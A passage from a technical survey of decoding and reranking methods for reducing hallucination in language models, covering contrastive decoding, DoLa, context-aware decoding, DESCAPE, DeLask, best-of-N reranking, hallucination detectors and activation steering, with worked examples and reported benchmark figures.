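| LLaMA-65B | Contrastive | 75.0% | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | DoLa | 54.3% | 49.2% | 4.8% |

Contrastive decoding gave the most truthful answers at all three sizes, but it also made the models decline to answer far more often. Chuang and colleagues suspect the prompt is responsible, because it mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply. Larger models follow the prompt better than LLaMA-7B does, and subtracting the smaller model's predictions exaggerates that difference. If so, the contrast amplified the ability to follow instructions rather than knowledge of the facts.

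DoLa had the opposite effect. With LLaMA-33B, it raised the share of truthful and informative answers by 17 percentage points, but it also raised the share of false answers from 37.5% to 43.6%. The model answered many questions that it had declined without DoLa, some correctly and some incorrectly. For example, it had declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

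The results for the other two models are better evidence that DoLa corrects errors. False answers fell from 61.2% to 51.2% with LLaMA-13B and from 49.8% to 45.7% with LLaMA-65B, even though both models also declined to answer less often. However, the automatic grading is not fully reliable. For LLaMA-33B with ordinary decoding, it rated 69.0% of answers as informative, while 38.1% were refusals. These add up to more than 100%, so some refusals must have been rated as informative.

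On the multiple-choice version, DoLa raised the MC2 score of LLaMA-65B from 46.9% to 64.6%, but MC1 only from 30.8% to 31.1%. The true answers gained a larger share of the probability, but a true answer ranked first only slightly more often. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model assigns the highest probability to the one correct continuation of a passage, the gains were mostly between one and four points.

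DoLa increases the time per token by only 1% to 8%. But Chuang and colleagues say it cannot correct misinformation acquired in training, and they found no gain in factual accuracy when they contrasted the layers of a small GPT-2 model. These tests used base models. Later re-tests of DoLa and contrastive decoding on instruction-tuned models, covered in a later section, were less favourable.

### With and without the source text

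A supplied document can provide a more direct contrast. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed, runs the same model with and without the document:

new logit = (1 + α) × s(with document) − α × s(without document)

This is the general formula with the document-based prediction as both s and s⁺. In the researchers' example, a document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA still answered "Two" when they asked how many times Argentina had won, because its training data was older. The document makes "Three" more probable, so the contrast raises its probability further.

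The largest gains came on tests where the document or instruction conflicts with what the model has memorised. NQ-Swap pairs ordinary questions with documents in which the answer has been replaced by a random name or other entity, and the model should give the replacement. In MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar proverb an unusual ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". The table compares the percentage of exact matches with α = 1 and with greedy decoding. The last column shows results for the original questions with unaltered documents.

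| Model | Decoding | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Greedy | 9.6% | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Context-aware | 37.7% | 50.6% | 34.0% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Greedy | 73.0% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Context-aware | 77.1% | 88.7% | 82.5% |

FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned and already followed the documents well without the intervention, so it had less to gain. It also lost three points on the original questions, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having seen them in training. The exact-match scores do not count abstentions separately.

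The technique also helped with summaries. An automatic measure of consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8 for LLaMA-30B on a set of news stories, and from 90.4 to 93.1 for FLAN-T5.

All of this evidence concerns intrinsic hallucination. Most of the answers that NQ-Swap counts as correct are factually false, because the researchers inserted them at random. As with FaithEval, a higher score therefore does not mean fewer factual errors.

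A 2026 variant replaces the document with an instruction. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, compare the model's prediction with and without a request such as one to answer honestly or harmlessly:

new log-probability = log p(with instruction) + k × a × [log p(with instruction) − log p(without instruction)]

The number k is fixed, while a depends on how GPT-4.1 rates the model's first answer, with a worse rating producing a stronger contrast. The technique needs no training, but it needs a complete first answer and a stronger model to grade it. It also relies on the model having learned how an honest answer would differ.

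### Factual-nucleus sampling

Factual-nucleus sampling gradually reduces the randomness of top-p sampling within each sentence, without a second prediction. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) argue that top-p sampling harms accuracy because it allows the same amount of randomness at every step. A sentence can begin in many ways, but once it has mentioned a person and an event, only one date may fit.

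The technique therefore lowers p with each token until it reaches a minimum:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the position of the token in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is the minimum. The value returns to p at the start of each sentence. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) used 0.9 for both p and λ and 0.7 for ω, so the values are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and then 0.7 for the rest of the sentence. If the most likely date has a probability of 75%, the model can still pick another date in the first two tokens of the sentence, but from the third token on it can only pick the most likely one.

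To test this, Lee and colleagues built a set of factual and non-factual prompts, modelled on the toxic and non-toxic prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. Their main error rate is the share of names in the continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. With factual prompts, a base model with 530 billion parameters had an error rate of 33.3% using top-p sampling at 0.9 and 20.9% using greedy decoding. But greedy decoding often repeated itself. Given a sentence about lung cancer, it produced the same estimate of new cases over and over until it reached the length limit. Factual-nucleus sampling is meant to keep some of the accuracy of greedy decoding without the repetition.

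The best-known result, a fall in the error rate from 33.3% to 14.5%, comes from combining the new sampling with further training on factual text. The training probably accounts for a good part of the gain, since 14.5% is also well below the original model's rate under greedy decoding. The measure also does not count abstentions, and a continuation that mentions only a few safe names would score well.

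Like ordinary top-p sampling, the technique cannot correct a date that the model wrongly ranks first.

### DESCAPE

Research since then has looked for more precise signals inside the model. In September 2026, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, introduced DESCAPE. They built on earlier evidence that models recall facts mainly in one component of their middle layers, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). They set the output of this component to zero in seven neighbouring layers and measured how far the log-probability of each candidate token fell:

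δ = log p(full model) − log p(model without those outputs)

This is another contrast between a stronger and a weaker prediction, but DESCAPE does not simply favour the tokens with the largest difference. The researchers found that names, numbers and answers had higher values than words such as "the", but also that false tokens had extreme values more often than other tokens. DESCAPE therefore gives a bonus for a moderate value and a penalty for a very high one:

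score = log p − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + 0.3 if δ is at least 0.5 and below 3

Llama 3.1 was asked which country in Northern Europe has had the best scores since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school pupils. It answered Finland with greedy decoding and Estonia, the reference answer, with DESCAPE. This could happen if, for example, Finland had a probability of 50% and a δ of 5, and Estonia had a probability of 30% and a δ of 2. With these made-up numbers, Finland's score is −0.69 − 1, or −1.69, and Estonia's is −1.20 + 0.3, or −0.90, so DESCAPE selects Estonia.

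DESCAPE uses a small trained network to estimate δ from the activations, because running the model twice at every step would be slow. It also keeps the five best partial answers at each step, as beam search does. It took 10% longer per token than greedy decoding.

Ryu and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, FActScore's biographies and three sets of factual questions. Each cell below gives the result with greedy decoding, then with DESCAPE.

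| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | TruthfulQA, combined with informativeness | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 62.0% | 44.4% → 48.5% | 47.1% → 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 67.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 47.0% → 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% → 66.4% | 39.7% → 42.2% | 40.7% → 40.8% |

DESCAPE raised Llama's combined score by making its answers more informative, although slightly fewer were truthful. The other two models became more truthful, but by less than two points.

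The 20-point gain on FActScore is large but hard to interpret because it appears with only one model. On a pilot sample of 100 prompts, Llama scored 57.8% with the same search procedure but without the penalty and bonus, and 61.6% with the full technique. This 3.8-point difference is a better estimate of what the signal contributes, although the sample is small. The biography results also omit the number of claims and the share of abstentions, which readers need to interpret precision.

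Llama's answers to short factual questions also became much longer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they grew from 12 tokens to 44, and the share that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. The share that contained the reference answer barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.8%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share containing the reference answer rose from 41.9% to 49.6%, but the answers were four times as long, which gives them more chances to include it.

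The researchers counted refusals only in a side test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Refusals rose from 0.33% with beam search to 1.67% with DESCAPE. This increase is small, but refusals may have risen more on the main tests.

Another result casts some doubt on the explanation. When the researchers used the exact value of δ instead of the small network's estimate, the combined TruthfulQA score was slightly lower for all three models. Mistral's truthfulness fell to 60.2%, below the 66.3% it scored with greedy decoding. If a high δ reliably marked errors, the exact value should work at least as well as an approximation.

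### DeLask

Three months earlier, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) proposed DeLask, which partly skips layers that seem to introduce errors. DeLask changes activations rather than logits, so it is strictly a form of steering, but it reads predictions from the layers as DoLa does.

For each layer in the upper half of the model, except the last ones, DeLask computes how the prediction changed from the layer before. It then compares that change with the previous one:

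Δⱼ = pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁

cⱼ = (Δⱼ · Δⱼ₋₁) / (‖Δⱼ‖ × ‖Δⱼ₋₁‖)

The value of c is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and −1 if the second reverses the first. If one layer makes Olympia more probable and the next makes it less probable again, c will be negative. Below a threshold such as −0.15, DeLask mixes the layer's activation h with that of the layer before:

new hⱼ = a × hⱼ + (1 − a) × hⱼ₋₁, where a = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × cⱼ))

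In Li and colleagues' best setting, *a* barely adapts to the size of the reversal, although they present it as doing so. β is 0.01 in that setting and *c* lies between −1 and 0 for these layers, so *a* stays between 0.497 and 0.5. In practice, DeLask averages the two activations whenever a reversal is large enough.

DeLask improved LLaMA3-8B on all seven tests, but only slightly. On TruthfulQA, MC1 rose from 39.7% to 41.7%, which is about 17 of the 817 questions, and MC2 rose from 57.1% to 58.8%. The gains were about one point on FACTOR and TriviaQA, and half a point on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. With LLaMA2-7B, MC1 rose from 33.5% to 35.0%. The main result matches the best of the TruthfulQA scores reported for several thresholds and values of β, so the researchers may have chosen the settings on the test itself. A second table gives the MC1 baseline of LLaMA3-8B as 27.7%, which is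 probably a misprint.

The TruthfulQA and TriviaQA results do not count abstentions. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores cannot show them because the model writes nothing, and the TriviaQA result gives only the share of correct answers.

The reasoning behind DeLask also conflicts with that behind DoLa. DoLa amplifies late changes in the prediction because they are supposed to add factual knowledge, while DeLask dampens late reversals because they are supposed to introduce errors. But a late reversal could also correct an error. If a layer replaces Seattle with Olympia after earlier layers had moved towards Seattle, c is just as negative as when Seattle replaces Olympia, so DeLask would weaken the correction.

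## Generating several answers and choosing one

Token reweighting has to change a word's probability before the rest of the sentence exists. Reranking waits until the model has finished writing, so the scorer can judge a complete claim. The usual form, called best-of-N, works as follows:

1. The model samples N answers to the same prompt, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. The scorer rates each answer.
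3. The system returns the answer with the highest rating.
4. If no answer reaches a minimum rating, the system can abstain.

Generating N answers takes about N times as much compute as generating one, and scoring them takes more. How much reranking helps depends on how often at least one of the answers is good and how often the scorer ranks a good one first.

### How much a perfect scorer could achieve

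Let e(q) be the chance that a single sampled answer to question q fails, meaning that it is false or toxic. If the samples are independent and the scorer always recognises a good answer, reranking fails only when all N answers fail:

failure rate on q = e(q)ᴺ

The overall failure rate is the average of e(q)ᴺ over all questions. Two invented cases show how much it matters how failures are spread across questions. In the first, every prompt yields toxic text 20% of the time. In the second, the model is wrong 10% of the time on half of a set of factual questions and every time on the other half.

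| Case | Failure rate, one answer | Failure rate, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 20% | 0.16% |
| Factual questions | 55% | 50.005% |

Choosing among four samples removes almost all the toxic text and almost all the errors on the easier factual questions, but none of the errors on the harder ones. Raising the average failure rate of 55% to the fourth power predicts a failure rate of 9%, which is far too low. As the number of samples grows, the failure rate approaches the share of questions that the model never gets right.

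The formula applies to both toxicity and factual errors. Some prompts may produce toxic text every time, and some factual errors are occasional slips that reranking can fix. The comparison holds only if factual errors are more concentrated in certain questions than toxic outputs are in certain prompts, and some evidence below suggests that they are.

### Abstaining, and scorers that make mistakes

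A perfect scorer would also detect when all four answers are wrong. The system could then abstain on the harder half of the factual questions, which would eliminate false answers without adding any right ones.

Real scorers make mistakes. Suppose a scorer accepts 95% of right answers but also 20% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer the scorer accepts. The table shows how this system would do on the same invented questions.

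| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no scorer | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Four answers, perfect scorer, no abstaining | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Four answers, perfect scorer, abstaining | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| One answer, imperfect scorer, abstaining | 42.8% | 11.0% | 46.3% |
| Four answers, imperfect scorer, abstaining | 48.8% | 30.7% | 20.5% |
| Sixteen answers, imperfect scorer, abstaining | 48.9% | 49.7% | 1.4% |

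Sampling more answers can make a system less reliable. With the imperfect scorer, going from one answer to four raises the share of right answers by six points and the share of wrong answers by almost twenty. On questions that the model always gets wrong, each extra sample is another chance for the scorer to accept a false answer.

The calculation assumes that the scorer's mistakes are independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the scorer will probably give it the same score, so extra samples will do less harm. A stricter threshold would also reduce the harm, although it would reject more right answers.

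An equally accurate scorer works much better in the toxicity example. If it let through 20% of toxic texts and 95% of harmless ones, toxic output would fall from 20% to 5%, and the system would still answer 99.8% of prompts. Most of the difference therefore comes from the questions for which the model never produces a good answer.

### Reranking laws

*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) compares reranking to sending the same message several times over a noisy line. It derives the same formula for a perfect scorer and then studies imperfect ones.

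One of their models of an imperfect scorer is the Mallows model, in which the chance of choosing an answer falls by a constant factor r with each step down the true ranking. A perfect scorer has r = 0, and one that chooses at random has r = 1. If each answer fails with probability ε, the failure rate is

([r(1 − ε) + ε]ᴺ − rᴺ) / (1 − rᴺ)

With ε at 20% and r at 0.5, the failure rate for four answers is 7.2%, compared with 0.16% for a perfect scorer. The imperfect scorer's failure rate still falls quickly as N grows, to about 0.03% for sixteen answers.

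Choosing answers better than random does not always reduce the failure rate to zero as the model generates more of them. Farinhas and colleagues give a counterexample in which the chance of being chosen falls linearly from the best answer to the worst. If 20% of generated answers fail, the failure rate among chosen answers levels off at 4%, no matter how many the model generates.

They also drop the assumption that samples are independent and let the chance of failure vary according to a Beta distribution. The failure rate is again an average of powers, but even with a perfect scorer it now falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to N^(−β), where β depends on how the failures are spread.

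To test this, they had DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write 200 programs for each of 400 Python problems. They fitted the formula on half of the problems and checked it on the other half. Their fitted values (α = 0.1 and β = 0.309) imply that a single program fails 24% of the time. With a perfect scorer, the failure rate would fall to 15% with four programs and about 4% with 200. If the samples were independent, four would have been enough to reach 0.4%. By this estimate, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many samples. These numbers are approximate because the fit for the perfect scorer was not exact.

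According to the theorems, failures eventually disappear, even with dependent samples and some imperfect scorers. But they assume that every question has some chance of getting a good answer, and the invented factual questions violate this assumption. A question about an obscure birthday that the model never learned may technically satisfy it, because a random guess could be right, but a scorer would then have to recognise the right date among hundreds of wrong ones.

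The main experiments also used tasks that suit reranking, because a system can run a program to see what it does, and a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. In the translation test, one scorer chose candidates using COMET-22, an automatic quality measure that the researchers also used to decide which translations had failed. That scorer did better than one that used a different measure, but part of its lead may come from this overlap.

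### Filters for toxic text

For toxicity, the scorer is usually a classifier that rejects any candidate scoring above a threshold. Some candidates are usually harmless, because toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts are probably rare even for an unfiltered model such as GPT-2 Large.

The classifier's biases carry over to the filter. If a classifier wrongly rejected 60% of harmless replies that mention gay people, it would reject all four candidates 13% of the time. Otherwise, it would tend to favour whichever reply avoided the subject. The grading should therefore not rely on the same classifier.

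Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues had LaMDA, a 2022 Google dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, generate 16 candidate replies to each message. The system removed replies that a safety classifier scored below a threshold, then ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were.

LaMDA's developers handled factual accuracy separately, by training the model to use a search system, a calculator and a translator and then revise its draft. This division fits the formula, because a filter can find a safe reply among 16 but cannot add a fact that is missing from all of them. However, the division was a design choice and does not show that reranking for factual accuracy would have failed.

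### Agreement among the answers

When answers are short, the scorer can count how often each one appears. In self-consistency, the model works through a problem several times, and the system returns the most common final answer, even if the reasoning that led to it varied.

A vote is much weaker than a perfect scorer. Suppose the model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state 60% of the time, Olympia 30% and Tacoma 10%. There is a 76% chance that at least one of four samples is Olympia, so a perfect scorer would usually choose the right answer. A vote becomes more likely to choose Seattle, the wrong answer, as the number of samples grows.

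*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this for majority votes. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation between voters also limits how much each one adds, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. A scorer that always picked the right answer when at least one model gave it would have got 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

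Long answers rarely match exactly, so the scorer has to measure how similar they are. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, choose the answer that shares the most words with the others. This can find the best answer in the set. In their example, one program returns the wrong type of output, another fails to remove the right characters, and a third gets both right. The third agrees with each of the others on one point, while the other two don't agree on either.

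The gains were smaller for summaries and translations than for programs. For factual answers, the score may also favour length, because it does not divide the overlap by the number of words in the answer. A longer answer with more unsupported details could score higher simply because it shares more words with the others.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) compares an answer with other samples and gives it a worse score when they contradict it. One version uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a similar check to determine when to abstain. The model answers once at temperature 0 and then k more times at temperature 1, and the system returns the original answer only if at least half of the others agree with it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it would probably fail this test.

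Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of samples in group c. If eight of ten answers are Olympia and two are Seattle, the entropy is 0.50. Ten different birthdays give 2.30, and ten identical answers give 0. Entropy is a single number for the whole question, so a system can use it to decide when to abstain but not which answer to return.

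All of these methods share the weakness noted earlier, that a myth repeated every time looks reliable.

### Entailment models and search

When a source text is supplied, the scorer can check each answer against it, which is better than checking whether the answers agree with each other. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used entailment models to choose between summaries of news articles. They scored each summary sentence by the highest probability that any sentence in the article entails it, then averaged these scores over the summary.

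They first tested reranking on 107 articles for which a summarisation model had produced both correct and incorrect summaries among five candidates. The model's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with BERT, the best of five entailment models, reduced that share to 28.0%, although a perfect scorer would have reached zero. Two of the other models made the results worse.

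The improvement did not recur in a second test. Falke and colleagues reranked 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles, using a weaker model called ESIM because BERT was unavailable. Incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking corrected 11 summaries but replaced 14 correct ones with incorrect ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The larger number of candidates may also have given ESIM more opportunities to rank an incorrect one first.

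In one summary, a former Australian prime minister's home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". According to the article, the home was built for him and opened for inspection after his death. All five entailment models gave the false sentence a probability of at least 96%, probably because most of its words appear in the article.

Later methods did better on Falke and colleagues' pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) introduced a method that generates questions about a summary and compares the answers given by the summary and the source. This method outperformed the entailment models. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) found that a standard entailment model's accuracy on its own task did not predict how well it reranked summaries,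 so a scorer needs to be tested on the kind of choices it will make.

Checking a summary against its source tests for intrinsic hallucination. Without a source, an entailment model can only judge whether an answer seems to follow from the question. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tried this on TruthfulQA, where a small entailment model ranked false answers above true ones about 69% of the time. Marín attributes this to wording, because the false answers state myths confidently while the true answers hedge more. Reranking answers with this model would probably increase errors.

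Searching the web can supply the missing source. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is about training, but it includes a prompt that could also be used to score candidate answers. A judge model reads search results and then rates an answer from 0 to 10, with 8 to 10 for any answer without factual errors, however incomplete. A reranker that used this scale could rank a short, vague answer above a more useful one with a small mistake.

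Cost is another problem. BAFE, the search-based grader described earlier, cost about 7 cents per long answer, so scoring ten answers would cost about 70 cents. If search results are available, it may be simpler to give them to the model before it answers. But HalluHard showed that models with search still misreport their sources, so checking the answer afterwards could also be useful.

### Self-assessment and probes

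The model that wrote an answer can also score it. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) show the model its own answer and compare the probabilities it gives to a tick and a cross as the next token. The system can return the answer with the highest score, or add up the scores of matching answers and return the answer with the highest total. If three samples give one answer with scores of 0.2 each, and two give another with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, the second answer has the higher total, 1.7 to 0.6.

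This self-assessment worked well in most of the settings tested, but no score was best with every method of choosing an answer. The experiments covered only mathematics problems and two versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper limits its claims to errors that occur when the model has the knowledge but fails to use it. Self-assessment is less promising for facts the model never learned.

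A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. Like steering, it requires access to the activations, but once they are available it adds little computation because it generates no text.

### PARALLAX

Many papers report that detectors can recognise hallucinations reliably, which would make them good at scoring candidate answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of this success comes from flawed tests. They evaluated 22 detection methods on six collections of answers, using 12 instruction-tuned open models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model on which they ran all 22 methods.

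Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

In four of the six collections (all but HaluBench and RAGTruth), the prompt contained the correct and false answers that the detectors were supposed to tell apart. To see how much the wording alone reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that measures only text similarity. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, whose false answers are usually longer, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

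| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Prediction of semantic entropy from activations | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
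| Variance of activations over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The score of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval when the model wrote its own answers. They conclude that most established detectors perform close to chance under controlled conditions, and that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only consistent exceptions. Across all 12 models, both probes averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT, but neither probe worked on RAGTruth.

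The general warning is convincing, but some details are not. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but the full results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. Several methods besides the two probes also scored at least 0.80 on HaluBench.

HaluBench may have a flaw of its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as a set of freely generated answers on which text similarity performs at chance, but that baseline scores 0.77 in their results. Marín lists HaluBench among the benchmarks whose false answers a language model wrote on request. If that is right, the probes may partly be detecting signs of deliberate fabrication. In Marín's test, a simple text-similarity method was right on 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs but only 69% to 78% of pairs in which a person had written the false answer from memory. That sample had only 212 pairs and one writer.

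The study also tested semantic entropy only indirectly, using probes meant to predict it from activations, which may lose information. Marín cites earlier work in which the original method had an AUROC of 0.79.

The TruthfulQA score of 0.27 in the last row is well below chance, so the detector ranked true answers as more suspicious than false ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that myths produce little variation between samples. This supports the earlier concern that a reranker favouring consistency would favour myths.

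Reranking improves accuracy very little when the scorer is close to chance. Suppose each answer to a question has a 50% chance of being right and the system chooses between two. If the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time, accuracy rises from 50% to 53.5%. If it did so 91% of the time, accuracy would rise to 70.5%.

Even an AUROC of 0.91 does not guarantee that a detector can pick the best of several answers, because it compares answers to different questions, while a reranker compares answers to the same question. A detector could get a high AUROC just by recognising obscure topics. It would then give all ten candidate birthdays for a little-known person the same bad score, which would help the system abstain but not choose between the birthdays.

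A probe may also fail on new kinds of questions. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on TruthfulQA and tested it on HaluBench, its AUROC was only 0.59. Anyone who uses a probe for reranking should therefore train and test it on questions like those users will ask, and measure how well it ranks answers to the same question.

### Direct tests on factual questions

Direct tests of best-of-N on facts are scarce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest one, which tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1, and a judge model compared the answers with the reference.

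For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so no scorer could have picked a correct answer for more than 44%. The questions were deliberately hard to guess, and the share with no correct answer would probably be lower for everyday facts. Still, the result is similar to the invented case in which the model always gets half of the questions wrong.

Choosing among the samples with a probe improved accuracy by an average of 12% relative to greedy decoding. A model that got 25% of the questions right with greedy decoding would get 28% right with the probe. This is a small gain for a thousand samples. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, so it may do worse on other subjects.

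*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used a hallucination detector to choose among ten answers to mathematics problems that GPT-4o mini had first answered wrongly. At least one of the ten answers was right for 56.4% of the problems. Majority voting chose a right answer for 25.8% of the problems, and the detector's average score over the whole answer did so for 31.8%, so the detector still missed many of the right answers. The result is also harder to apply to facts, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but cannot work out a fact such as someone's birthday.

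*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) reports a much larger gain on long factual answers. A modified version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Probes flagged doubtful claims, the model generated 32 possible corrections or retractions for each, and another probe helped choose the best. However, the researchers had also retrained the model to write these corrections, and the improvement was only slightly smaller without this selection step. Some of the gain may come from retractions, which remove a false claim without supplying the right one.

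Gekhman and colleagues also added the correct answer to the candidates whenever the model had failed to produce it. For 9% of the questions, the probe then ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. The activations seem to contain some factual information that rarely appears in sampled answers. Reranking cannot use this information, because the right answer is never among the candidates, but an intervention that changes the activations during generation might.

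## Shifting a model's internal activations

Steering could in principle bring out a fact that is present in a model's activations but missing from its sampled answers. It could also just change how the model behaves when it lacks the fact, for example by making it more evasive. Either effect can raise a truthfulness score.

### Finding and applying a direction

Steering assumes that a trait of the text, such as rudeness, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the trait the text should show. The usual procedure has five steps:

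1. Collect contrasting examples, such as true and false answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on each example and record the activation at a particular layer and token.
3. Subtract the average unwanted activation from the average wanted one.
4. Try several layers and strengths on other examples and keep the best combination.
5. Add the resulting direction to the activation at every token while the model writes.

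If h⁺ and h⁻ are the wanted and unwanted activations, the third and fifth steps are

r = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

new h = h + α × r

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. A developer can also remove a direction. Dividing r by its length gives v, a direction of length 1, and then

new h = h − (v · h) × v

The product v · h measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Subtracting that amount leaves nothing of it.

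A made-up example with activations of only two numbers (real ones have thousands) shows what happens as the strength grows. The model is asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The first number reflects how firmly it rejects the myth, and the second how evasive it is. The wanted examples have activations (2, 2) and (4, 2), with a mean of (3, 2). The unwanted ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the direction (2, 1). The wanted examples happened to be slightly more evasive, so the direction contains some evasiveness, and increasing the strength adds more of it along with more firmness.

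Suppose the next token can be "Yes" (which repeats the myth), "No", or "I" (which begins "I have no comment"). For an activation (x, y), let their logits be 3, x + 1 and 3y − 3, respectively. The model's activation starts at (1, 1).

| Strength α | Activation | "Yes" | "No" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 2.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
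| 4 | (9, 5) | 0.01% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

At steering strength 1, the right answer, "no", becomes the most probable. At higher strengths, the false answer keeps getting rarer, but the model increasingly declines to comment instead of saying no. TruthfulQA counts declining to comment as truthful, so the share of truthful answers would rise from 29% to almost 100%, even though the model gives the right answer less often at strength 4 than with no steering.

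At strength 4, the activation is also far from every example used to find the direction, and a real model may produce poor text there. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) found that high strengths made the writing worse, so it limited the range.

Another problem is that the same shift applies to every activation. If a different prompt already puts the model at (3, 2), adding the direction moves it to (5, 3), where it is as likely to decline as to answer. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises simple addition for ignoring how much of the wanted behaviour is already present.

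Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, instead set a target for how far the activation should lie along the direction and add only what is missing:

new h = h + (target − v · h) × v

They prove that this is the smallest change that reaches the target. A target of 0 gives the formula for removing a direction. In the example, a target equal to the strength at (3, 2) would move (1, 1) by the full (2, 1) but leave (3, 2) unchanged. Their complete method also estimates how later layers will transform the shift.

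### Inference-time intervention

The best-known attempt to steer a model towards truth is inference-time intervention (ITI). In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested the method on LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. ITI acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them.

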